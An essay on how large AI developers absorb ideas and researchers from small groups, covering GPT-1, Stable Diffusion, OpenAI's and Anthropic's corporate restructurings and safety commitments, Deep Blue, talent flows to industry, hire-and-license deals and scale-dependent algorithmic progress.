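GPT-1 took 0.96 petaflop-days to train, according to *LLMs之GPT:《Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training》翻译与解读*, which translates OpenAI's announcement into Chinese. That is about 8.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, around a hundred times the estimate for ULMFiT, but only a month's work for one machine with eight GPUs. OpenAI said that using such ordinary hardware and so little text left plenty of room for improvement. Google's BERT followed in October. It also used pretraining and fine-tuning, but it learned by filling in hidden words. Its larger version took four days to train on 64 of Google's own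 chips.

Several groups were close to the same idea in 2018. In *NLP's ImageNet moment has arrived*, Ruder groups ULMFiT and OpenAI's model with ELMo, a system from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. All three pretrained a whole network, when the usual practice had been to pretrain only the first layer. So this kind of pretraining would probably have spread soon even without ULMFiT.

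Training GPT-1 took one machine for a month, which a university could have afforded, so lack of money doesn't explain why fast.ai didn't build it. Howard disliked building things on large computers because most people don't have them. He had also already founded two companies, had enough money to live on, and wanted to do something more useful. Some of the group kept looking for cheap methods. *Efficient multi-lingual language model fine-tuning*, by Ruder, Czapla and colleagues, describes a successor to ULMFiT that beat the multilingual version of BERT after training on 100 labelled documents.

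Money mattered more once OpenAI and Google made their models much larger. By the time of GPT-3 in 2020, two people with a few GPUs could not have kept up. As Teece's theory would predict, most of the commercial value of pretraining went to companies with computers and customers. But the theory assumes that inventors want to profit, and Howard didn't try to.

### Stable Diffusion and its sponsor

The inventors of latent diffusion, a method for generating images, developed it further because a sponsor paid for the computers. Robin Rombach, Andreas Blattmann and three colleagues published the method in December 2021. Their research group had moved from Heidelberg University to LMU Munich, and one of the five, Patrick Esser, worked at the start-up Runway.

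A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. To make a new picture, it starts with pure noise and cleans it up over many steps, guided by a written description. Doing this for every pixel is slow, so Rombach and his colleagues trained a separate network to compress pictures, ran the diffusion on the compressed version, and expanded the result at the end. Stable Diffusion compresses a picture of 512 by 512 pixels from 786,432 numbers to 16,384, so the model processes 48 times fewer numbers at each step.

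Stability AI, a London start-up, provided the computing power to train a large model this way. Training took about 150,000 processor-hours on Nvidia A100s, according to the model's documentation. Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, put the market price at $600,000, or $4 per processor-hour. He said they used 256 processors, so the work would have taken about 24 days. The pictures came from LAION, a non-profit whose volunteers had collected links to billions of captioned images on the web.

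In August 2022 the partners released Stable Diffusion as an open-weight model, small enough to run on a good home graphics card. Users probably gained the most, since they got a capable image generator for free. Two months later Stability AI raised $101 million, about 170 times the stated cost of the training run. The universities gained citations and reputation, and several of the inventors took jobs at Stability AI.

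Stability AI had bought fame and a head start for $600,000, but its advantage did not last because it had very little that it could defend against imitators. It rented its computers from Amazon, hadn't invented the method, and had given the model away, so other companies could sell services built on Stable Diffusion without paying it. Runway released the next version itself. Mostaque resigned in March 2024, when the company was short of cash, and Rombach and some of his colleagues left to start their own firm.

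### OpenAI's change from charity to company

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit. Its backers, who included Elon Musk and Sam Altman, announced pledges of $1 billion, but OpenAI later said it had received about $130 million in donations. Its founders promised to encourage researchers to publish and to share any patents with the world.

By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computers and staff. In March that year they set up a company controlled by the non-profit and capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their money, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July.

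Microsoft had its own reasons. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, had warned in an email that year that the company was "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML scale". *What the AI Insiders Knew (and When They Knew It)* (Andrews, 2026), a history by the head of a software firm, quotes the email. Each side had something the other lacked, as in the partnerships Teece describes. He also warns that a partner may learn the technology and become a competitor. Microsoft obtained rights to use OpenAI's models in its own products, and the two companies later competed for some of the same customers.

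In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, and Altman returned within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him, but the company would have been worth very little without its staff or Microsoft, its main supplier of computing power.

OpenAI changed its legal form again in October 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns, and it no longer had a cap on profits. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The Foundation still appoints the company's directors, but if profits become enormous, it will get less than under the old terms, which gave it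 everything above the cap.

### Anthropic's path to the stock market

Anthropic took investors' money from the start. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left in December 2020 with his sister Daniela and several senior colleagues, and they founded Anthropic as a public benefit corporation in early 2021. According to Andrews, it raised $124 million in its first funding round and $30 billion in its February 2026 round, at a valuation of $380 billion.

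Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion, beating the record of $75 billion that SpaceX had set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The company was valued at $1.5 trillion when trading began, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). The shares closed the first day just above $97, 17% over the offer price, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

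Anthropic still spends far more than it earns. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the company's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025 but that it lost $42 billion. Some of that loss may be accounting charges rather than cash. Even so, Anthropic depends on investors who expect much larger profits later. It also warned them in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

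### What investors' money changes

Publication is the easiest change to observe. A company that must earn money from a method that others can easily copy has a strong reason to keep it secret. OpenAI described GPT-1's design and training in detail in 2018, but when it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data, hardware and methods, citing both competition and safety. Safety was more than a commercial excuse, since OpenAI had raised it before setting up its capped-profit company in March 2019. It predicted in its April 2018 charter that safety concerns would reduce its publishing, and in February 2019 it held back the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse. But fear of misuse alone would not explain why OpenAI also cited competition when it released GPT-4.

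Revenue also makes it more expensive to delay a release. Anthropic had trained a first version of Claude by the spring of 2022, when it had almost no customers to lose, and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT had brought what the public could use closer to Claude. By July 2026 Anthropic was taking in about $1.25 billion a week, and its customers could switch to a competitor. A company in that position can still delay a release, but it has to explain the cost to its shareholders.

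The clearest test of a safety commitment is whether a company keeps it when doing so becomes expensive. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards required at each. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI.

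Anthropic dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said it made the change to keep what had worked and to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now provides for a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and external review, and begins with recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, adds that the company had hoped for an industry consensus on the risks, but none came. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

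This argument has some merit. If competitors really would continue at the same speed, Anthropic would lose influence by pausing and do little to reduce the danger. The argument is weaker for a leading company, because competitors may be hurrying partly to catch up. The original commitment also had some value as an example. GovAI notes that policies of this kind became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

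Critics mainly objected that a promise to pause is useful only if it holds under competitive pressure. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Many now expected the company to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business plans.

On 18 November, the day before the listing, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, led the campaign and had gathered more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to its newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

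The signatories are an unusual mix. They include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos (Constantin, 2026, *'Not a safe AI company'*). Distrust of Anthropic clearly extends beyond one camp. However, some signatories run AI companies, and the statement does not compare Anthropic's safeguards with those of its competitors. The signatories also write that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges", a poor description of the February change, which Anthropic announced publicly.

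It is hard to tell how much investors influenced the February decision. Anthropic attributed it to competition and weak regulation, and a non-profit at the frontier would have faced the same competitors. But Anthropic was also raising $30 billion that month, and investors were unlikely to welcome a rule that could stop development for an unknown period.

### Whether a frontier group can do without revenue

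The case for taking investors' money rests largely on how fast training costs grew. The computing used in OpenAI's largest training run grew much faster than computing power became cheaper, so the run's cost probably rose nearly eightfold a year up to GPT-4, unless OpenAI made up the difference by using the same machines for longer. To keep pace, a donor who gave $10 million one year would have had to give about $77 million the next and $590 million the year after. Microsoft's first investment alone was nearly eight times what OpenAI reported receiving in donations.

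Supporters of Anthropic's approach add that safety researchers need access to the most capable models, and that a developer has more influence over industry practice and regulation if it has a leading model. They argue that a careful group that refuses to sell anything will soon be studying old models while less careful companies build the new ones.

A research group doesn't need revenue as long as someone else pays. Alphabet supported DeepMind for years. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and it had raised $3 billion by April 2025 without a product to sell, according to Andrews. But a parent company can stop paying, and investors eventually want a return. Governments could fund a laboratory without expecting a profit, although they would have their own demands.

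The usual reply is that revenue changes what a group does once it reaches the frontier. It must keep its methods secret, release models on a schedule that customers will accept, and avoid promises that might stop it from selling. If it ends up behaving much like its competitors, its presence at the frontier adds competition but little safety. Anthropic's record partly supports this reply. But less than two weeks after the listing, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model to improve security and alignment, which a company that cared only about sales would have had little reason to do.

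## How ideas and people reach the larger developer

ULMFiT reached OpenAI through a paper, and latent diffusion reached Stability AI through a partnership with its inventors. Large developers can also hire the researchers, buy their company, or license its technology while hiring its best staff. Companies spend billions of dollars on some of these deals, even though papers are free to read, because a paper leaves out much of what its authors know.

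### Papers, code and weights

A paper gives other developers an idea, a description of the design and some evidence that it works. The evidence can matter more than the design. ULMFiT's results showed that pretraining on general text was worth trying, though OpenAI didn't copy its method. OpenAI also got the Transformer from a Google paper.

Research papers usually leave out failed attempts. The AlexNet paper included the final settings but not how Alex Krizhevsky had arrived at them or what he would have tried next. Researchers pick up this knowledge by working together, and much of it never gets written down.

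Released code supplies some of what papers leave out. Krizhevsky released the program that ran his networks on graphics cards, so other groups didn't have to write their own. Released weights contain the results of training, so people who downloaded Stable Diffusion didn't have to pay to train it themselves.

Outsiders can't tell from the weights alone how the developer chose the data or why the model behaves as it does. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, note that companies may release code and weights while withholding the training data or the tools they used for evaluation. Outsiders can run and adapt such a model, but they can't retrain it with one thing changed to see what difference that makes.

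### Absorptive capacity

Even a complete paper is useful only to someone who can understand it and tell whether it matters. The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal called this ability absorptive capacity in 1990. They defined it as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially, and argued that firms build it largely by doing research themselves. In their model, a firm's useful knowledge is

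z = M + γ(θS + T)

where M is the firm's own research, S is its competitors' research, θ is the share of that research that leaks out, and T is knowledge from universities and other outside sources. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the firm's absorptive capacity, and it rises with M.

Suppose the outside knowledge, θS + T, is 100 units. A firm with 10 units of its own research and a γ of 0.5 has 10 + 50 = 60 units of useful knowledge. If it cuts its research to 2 units and γ falls to 0.1, it has only 2 + 10 = 12, so cutting 8 units of research loses it 48 units of useful knowledge. Economists had usually argued that leaks discourage research, because competitors can benefit from it without doing it themselves. Cohen and Levinthal pointed out that leaks can also encourage research, since a firm has to do some of its own to benefit from everyone else's.

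The theory was tested on American manufacturers of the 1970s, and nobody can measure γ directly for an AI company. Still, it fits Google's early interest in neural networks. Google started its deep learning project, Google Brain, in 2011. Around the same time Navdeep Jaitly, one of Geoffrey Hinton's students, showed during an internship at Google that Toronto's methods could improve its speech recognition. So when AlexNet appeared in 2012, Google already had people who could judge the result and computers to develop it on.

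Open-weight models reduce the expertise a company needs to use somebody else's work. A few programmers can build a product on such a model. Improving the model itself still takes researchers, and a company without them can try to hire the people who did the original work.

### How Deep Thought became Deep Blue

IBM did this with a chess machine. Feng-hsiung Hsu, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, started the project in 1985. The best chess computers of the time relied mainly on brute force. They searched possible sequences of moves and scored each resulting position, so a faster machine could look further ahead. Hsu refined the design of Belle, a chess machine from Bell Laboratories, and fitted its move generator onto a single chip. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) recalls that one of his aims was to find out what would happen if a machine like Belle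 ran about a thousand times faster.

Hsu's chess chip took about six months to design, according to *Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995). Hsu and several fellow students used it in Deep Thought, which in 1988 became the first computer to beat a grandmaster in tournament play. Hsu had described the chip at a conference in 1987, so IBM could have tried to build its own version, but it instead hired Hsu and two of his colleagues, Murray Campbell and Thomas Anantharaman, in 1989 and 1990.

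Garry Kasparov, the world champion, easily beat Deep Thought in October 1989. The defeat gave the team a way to estimate how fast a machine it needed. Kasparov's rating was about 350 points higher, and the team thought he might have gained the equivalent of another 200 by studying the computer's games. Searching one ply deeper (a ply is a move by one player) had been worth about 200 points in earlier machines, and took about six times as much computation. The team therefore needed three more plies. Deep Thought searched about 700,000 positions a second, so the new machine would have to search

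700,000 × 6³ ≈ 150 million positions a second

IBM paid for eight years of work towards this goal. The figures below come from Hsu and colleagues and from a later account, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu's *Deep Blue* (2001).

| Machine | Chess chips | Positions per second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Thought (1988–89) | Usually 2 | 700,000 | Beat a grandmaster, lost to Kasparov |
| Deep Thought 2 (1991–95) | Up to 24 | 3–5 million with 14 chips | Beat the Danish national team 3–1 |
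| Deep Blue, first version (1996) | 216 | 50–100 million | Lost to Kasparov 4–2 |
| Deep Blue, second version (1997) | 480 | 126 million on average | Beat Kasparov 3.5–2.5 |

The largest job was designing a new chip, which took more than three years. It had over a million transistors, compared with about 36,000 in the student version, and could both generate moves and score positions. IBM also supplied one of its parallel supercomputers to coordinate the chips.

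After the defeat in 1996, the team decided that the machine's search was good enough and spent most of its time improving how the machine scored positions. The team increased the number of features the chip could recognise, such as trapped pieces or an exposed king, from about 6,400 to more than 8,000. Some of the new features corrected weaknesses exposed in the games against Kasparov or in practice games against Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster who worked with the team.

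The 1997 version of Deep Blue was slightly slower on average than the team had estimated in 1989. It's unclear how much of the improvement over 1996 came from speed, because the team more than doubled the number of chips and redesigned how the machine scored positions at the same time. IBM's money made both changes possible, but the central idea had come from Carnegie Mellon. Campbell and colleagues describe the final move generator as an extended version of Deep Thought's.

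IBM hired the people who could take the design further, but it didn't keep all of them. The paper *Deep Blue* has three authors, and by August 2001 only Campbell was still at IBM. Hsu was at Compaq, and Joseph Hoane, who had joined the team at IBM in 1990, was at Sandbridge Technologies.

### Researchers who leave universities

IBM's recruitment was an early case of a common pattern. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (2026), Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues matched published papers to American employment records and followed 42,000 AI researchers. The share employed outside universities rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. The study counts anyone whose published papers are mostly in AI as a researcher, so some may no longer do research.

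Pay is an obvious reason to move. In 2015 dollars, earnings at the top 1% of AI researchers in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021. At universities they rose from $301,000 to $392,000. Moves from universities increased mainly because more young researchers joined established firms, which Akcigit and colleagues define as firms at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees.

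In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues inferred job moves from the employers that 60,701 researchers listed on their papers. They found that 8% had moved from universities to industry. Researchers in deep learning and those with more influential papers were more likely to leave. The study also compared the citations of researchers who moved with those of similar researchers who stayed. After a move, a researcher's citation rank rose at first and then slipped by about 0.7% a year.

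The 8% figure is the share of researchers whose papers show a move, while the 68% figure also includes everyone who went straight into a company after a degree. Publication records miss people who stop publishing when they change jobs, so 8% is probably too low.

The same group's follow-up, *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), found that young, highly cited researchers from leading institutions were the most likely to leave, and that their work tended to become less novel and less influential afterwards. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* describes a 2025 model based on nearly seven million papers. In that model, highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times as likely to move to industry in the following year as researchers with ten years' experience and average citations.

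Companies may use papers to decide whom to hire, or ambitious researchers may publish more before they leave. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) separates these explanations using data from ICLR, a leading AI conference that publishes referees' scores for both accepted and rejected papers. Among about 18,000 authors who first submitted work between 2017 and 2020, it compares accepted authors with rejected ones who had similar scores, backgrounds and job histories.

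Having a paper accepted raised a researcher's chance of moving to one of six big technology firms by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. The effect was strongest for students and postdoctoral researchers. Among students, an accepted paper helped men get jobs at the big firms and women get permanent-track university posts.

This is fairly good evidence that companies use papers to help decide whom to recruit. When a small group publishes a promising method, it therefore gives away the method and makes its researchers easier to poach. The study probably misses part of the effect, because it counts only moves to six firms (Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM) and so excludes moves to OpenAI or Anthropic.

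Researchers who move to companies publish much less. Akcigit and colleagues estimate that they write 65% fewer papers a year than similar researchers who move between universities, and obtain 530% more patents. The patent increase is from a very low base, and the chance of obtaining any patent in a year rises by only six percentage points. Miserocchi and colleagues found that researchers' output of AI papers fell 46% five years after a move to a big firm, compared with researchers who took permanent-track university jobs. They calculate that about 1,050 AI papers a year are missing from the public record as a result.

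That figure is rough, because researchers who want a job at Google may publish unusually many papers beforehand, which would exaggerate the later fall. The number of highly cited AI papers by people who moved to the big firms increased, so the public may have lost fewer important ideas than the fall in papers suggests.

Universities supply industry with professors as well as published research. Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, searched LinkedIn profiles and found 211 North American AI professors who left for industry, fully or partly, between 2004 and 2018. One left in 2004, compared with 40 in 2017 and 40 in 2018. Google and DeepMind together hired 22 of the 211, Amazon hired 16 and Microsoft hired 12, while 62 founded their own companies. Seventy kept a university post alongside the new job.

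Gofman and Jin then asked whether these departures affected students. They compared the share of AI professors who had left each university with the number of its later graduates who founded AI start-ups, adjusting for the university, the year and the department's ranking. When the share of tenured professors who had left four to six years before graduation was one standard deviation higher, nearly 5% fewer graduates founded AI start-ups, and those start-ups raised about 20%, or $1.66 million, less in early funding.

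Departures only one to three years before graduation had no clear effect, perhaps because those students had already taken the professors' courses. Start-ups in other kinds of software did not suffer, so a general decline at the affected universities is unlikely to explain the result. But the average university produced fewer than one AI founder a year, so the 5% fall is small in absolute terms. If the fall is real, hiring by large companies slightly reduces the number of small groups founded later.

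### Buying the company

After AlexNet won its contest in 2012, the Chinese search company Baidu offered Hinton, Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever about $12 million to join it. Hinton guessed that others might pay more, so the three set up DNNresearch, a company with no products and no plans to make any, and invited companies that wanted to hire them to bid for it at auction.

The journalist Cade Metz reconstructs the sale in his book *Genius Makers* (2021). Hinton held the auction by email from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe in December 2012, during the field's main conference. Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind took part. Each bid had to be at least $1 million higher than the last, and the auction would end if an hour passed without one. DeepMind, then a two-year-old start-up that could offer only its own shares, dropped out first. Microsoft gave up at about $22 million. Google and Baidu kept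 bidding until the price reached $44 million, when Hinton stopped the auction and chose Google, where he wanted to work.

Google could already read the AlexNet paper for free, so it paid almost $15 million a person mainly for what the three researchers might do next. The purchase also kept them from going to Baidu. As with any purchase of a team, Google benefited only while the people stayed. Sutskever left for OpenAI in 2015, Krizhevsky left in 2017, and Hinton left in 2023.

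In January 2014, Google bought DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded in London in 2010. Facebook had also tried to buy the company. A month before the sale, DeepMind researchers had published a program that learned to play seven Atari video games from screen images. It beat earlier methods on six of the games and a skilled human player on three. DeepMind had almost no revenue, and press reports put the price at between $400 million and $650 million.

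Buying a whole laboratory keeps colleagues, managers and research plans together, which hiring a few people does not. After Google bought it, DeepMind stayed in London under Hassabis and continued to publish. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker of the University of Washington. Chesterman and Loy treat the prize as a sign that the frontier of discovery is moving away from universities. DeepMind's program, AlphaFold, predicts the shapes of proteins, and it was trained on structures that academic scientists had worked out and published over decades.

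DeepMind's founders also tried to keep some control over how Google used their work by asking for a ban on military use and an ethics board, but Google never disclosed who was on the board. DeepMind's leaders later spent years negotiating for more legal independence, until Google ended the talks in 2021. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in 2023, and in February 2025 it dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. The founders had the most bargaining power before the sale, and afterwards they depended on Google's goodwill to get what they had asked for.

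### Hire-and-license deals

Since 2024, large companies have often hired a start-up's key people without buying the start-up. In a hire-and-license deal, the founders and selected researchers take jobs at the large company, which pays the start-up for a licence to use its technology. The licence is usually non-exclusive, so the start-up may also license the technology to others. The start-up uses part of the money to repay its investors and continues with its remaining staff, its product and its customers.

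Microsoft made the first big deal of this kind in March 2024 with Inflection, a start-up that had built the chatbot Pi. It hired Suleyman, who had left Google to co-found Inflection, along with the chief scientist and most of the roughly 70 employees. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, most of it to license Inflection's models. Inflection kept its name and turned to selling AI services to businesses.

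A company can use such a deal to get back people it has lost, as Google did with the founders of Character.AI. Noam Shazeer, who wrote the Transformer paper with seven others, and Daniel De Freitas had developed a conversational program at Google. They left in 2021 after Google declined to release it to the public, and founded Character.AI. Their service, which opened in September 2022, let people design characters and chat with them. By March 2023 the company had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1 billion, but it was training its own models and needed ever more computing power.

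In August 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's models and buy out its investors. Shazeer, De Freitas and about 30 of the company's roughly 130 employees moved to Google, where Shazeer became one of Gemini's technical leaders. Character.AI kept its millions of users and said it would rely more on models from other developers. The billions Google spent to rehire Shazeer show that little of his value to the company was in his best-known paper, which Google had published itself.

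Google still faced some of Character.AI's problems, although it had not bought the company. The mother of a 14-year-old boy sued both companies in October 2024. Her son had killed himself after long conversations with one of Character.AI's characters. A judge refused to dismiss the claims against Google at an early stage, and both companies agreed to settle in January 2026.

The main legal question is whether these deals are mergers. American companies must notify the competition authorities before they buy shares or assets above a certain value, and then wait. Hiring employees doesn't count as buying assets, and taking a non-exclusive licence generally doesn't either, so companies can complete a hire-and-license deal within days. The authorities can still challenge a deal afterwards if they can show that it was in effect an acquisition that harmed competition.

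Britain's Competition and Markets Authority ruled in September 2024 that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a merger, because Microsoft had acquired a working team and its know-how. It cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. The European Commission also regarded the deal as a merger but had no power to review it. Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that the US Justice Department was examining Google's arrangement with Character.AI.

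If a large company hires the people who made a start-up a serious competitor, competition suffers in much the same way whether or not the start-up survives on paper. Defenders of these deals reasonably point out that people are free to change jobs and that a start-up which can't afford its next training run may otherwise collapse, but neither point is a reason for the deal to avoid the review an ordinary purchase would face.

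Employees can also do badly, as in the sale of Windsurf, a maker of programming tools, in July 2025. OpenAI's agreement to buy the company for about $3 billion lapsed. Google then paid about $2.4 billion for a licence and hired the chief executive, a co-founder and some of the researchers. Most of the staff, more than 200 people, stayed at Windsurf, and many initially expected to get little from the deal. Three days later another start-up, Cognition, bought what was left, including the product and the brand, and gave the employees a share of the proceeds.

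Licence-and-hire deals have spread beyond language models. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay a reported $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence from Groq, a designer of AI chips, and hired its founder and president. In January 2026 Google DeepMind made a much smaller deal of the same kind to hire the chief executive and several engineers of Hume AI, which makes voice software. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, said that month that his agency would look at whether companies were using such deals to avoid merger review.

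### What small groups can still learn

Large developers share less of their knowledge with smaller groups than they used to. When Google published the Transformer, a university group or start-up could build on it right away. Stanford HAI reports that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code and made the code open source for only four. In 2020, models with open-source training code were about as common as models released without their code. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also keep the size and training details of several of their largest models secret.

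A broader measure, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, has also fallen. It scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their data, computing power, models and the effects of their use. Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026) reports that the average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers behind the index changed some of the questions and companies that year, which may explain part of the fall.

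The change is visible at DeepMind, which released AlphaFold 3 less openly than AlphaFold 2. It published AlphaFold 2 in 2021 with its code, and scientists soon built other tools on it. When it published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, it withheld the code and offered a website with a limited number of predictions a day. After hundreds of scientists protested, DeepMind released the code and weights six months after publication, but only for non-commercial use.

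Patents don't make up for the missing papers. A patent has to describe the invention, so a small group can read about the method but may need the owner's permission to use it. Companies can also choose not to patent their most valuable methods. Data preparation and training tricks are easy to keep secret because outsiders can rarely tell from a finished model which ones its developer used.

When a large company demonstrates a new ability, small groups can still learn that the problem is solvable. They can also test the finished model, even if it is available only through the developer's own service, as 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were. This helps them choose what to work on, but they learn little about how to do it.

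Chesterman and Loy think universities should respond by concentrating on work that companies have less reason to do, such as checking results, documenting where data came from and asking inconvenient questions. They also favour publicly funded computers for research. Independent checking is valuable but hard to do well on a model whose data and training are secret. Universities that stopped building models would also lose some of the absorptive capacity they need to understand models built by others.

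The most useful lessons now come from developers that still disclose how they work. DeepSeek has published detailed reports on its main models, and the Allen Institute for AI releases the weights, data and code for its Olmo models. Stanford HAI notes that Olmo 3.1 Think 32B matched xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, largely because the institute chose its training data carefully. A university group can study exactly how the institute did this, though it would still need a lot of computing power to repeat the training.

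## What the larger developer adds

A laboratory with little computing power can underrate its own discovery, because some methods only slightly outperform their predecessors in short training runs but greatly outperform them in long ones. Such a method can be worth more to a large developer than to its inventors. Large developers also add engineers, data and sometimes further ideas, and these contributions are hard to tell apart without looking closely at particular cases.

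### Methods that improve with scale

Researchers compare training methods by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method reduces the training compute needed for the same performance. Most earlier studies treated this factor as a fixed number. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treat it as a function of compute, f(C). If the old method reaches a certain performance with compute C, the new method needs only

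C / f(C)

If the old method uses 10¹⁸ FLOP and f(C) is 20 at that point, the new method needs 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If f(C) is 20 at every scale, a small-scale test is enough to measure the method's value. But f(C) changes with C for a scale-dependent innovation, so a small-scale test can be badly misleading.

Gundlach and his co-authors, most of them at MIT, wanted to explain an estimate that better algorithms had made the training of language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They first ran ablation experiments on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapping one component at a time for an older or alternative one and measuring how much compute each version needed to reach the same prediction error. The largest efficiency gain from any single change was 1.87 times, which came from moving the step that keeps the network's internal values in a stable range from after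 each layer's main calculation to before it. A better rule for adjusting parameters gave 1.67 times, and a newer way of encoding word positions gave 1.44.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains from four changes made since 2017 predicts a gain of 3.55 times, but together the changes gave only 1.33 times. Moving from an LSTM, the older network that ULMFiT used, to a modern Transformer gave a gain of 7.9 times, not the 21.7 times expected from the separate results. Gundlach et al. compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would run worse than it did in a Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

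They then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters for Transformers and up to 20.5 million for LSTMs. To each set of results they fitted a curve of the form

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, and A is a constant. The 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α sets how fast the rest of the loss falls as compute grows. It was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's advantage keeps widening. It was about 8 times at small scale, 29 times at a lower loss, and about 77 times at the compute levels of 2017, the year Google published the design. A Transformer without the later refinements had almost the same exponent as the modern one, at 0.089.

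The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase into the model. DeepMind researchers working on a model called Chinchilla found in 2022 that the model and the text should grow at about the same rate. The two rules give similar results in the range Kaplan's group tested, but the results differ more in larger runs. Gundlach and his co-authors used formulas, without running an experiment, to calculate that the gain from the 2022 rule was 3.7 times at 2023 compute levels.

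For that year they reconstruct a total gain of about 3,360 times over the LSTM. The switch to the Transformer accounts for 352, the new division of compute for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6. These factors multiply, so the researchers compare them in logarithms. The two scale-dependent changes together give 1,309 times, and

log 1,309 / log 3,360 ≈ 0.88

which is the 88% of the reconstructed gain that they attribute to scale-dependent changes. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, by contrast, a decade of better algorithms may have been worth only about 20 times, less than the 32 times that Moore's law would give for hardware over ten years.

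### Two laboratories test the same idea

The fitted curves make it possible to work out what two laboratories would see if each tried the Transformer against an LSTM. With rounded figures, the curves give

f(C) ≈ (C / 9 × 10¹²)^0.28

so the gain nearly doubles each time compute rises tenfold. Laboratory A can spare 10¹⁶ FLOP for a quick test, under an hour on a good graphics card of 2017. It finds a gain of about 7. Laboratory B spends 10²⁰ FLOP and finds a gain of about 94.

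Now suppose that both laboratories implement the new idea badly and lose nine tenths of its benefit, which easily happens with an unfamiliar design. A finds that the Transformer is only 0.7 times as good as the LSTM and drops it. B still sees a ninefold gain and puts more people on it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes the same point about judgement, that a researcher with more compute needs less skill to recognise a good idea.

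Laboratory A's disadvantage doesn't last forever. A machine with eight H100s can now run B's test overnight, so a university with one could easily discover the Transformer's advantage today. It would still miss a method whose advantage appears only at 10²⁴ FLOP.

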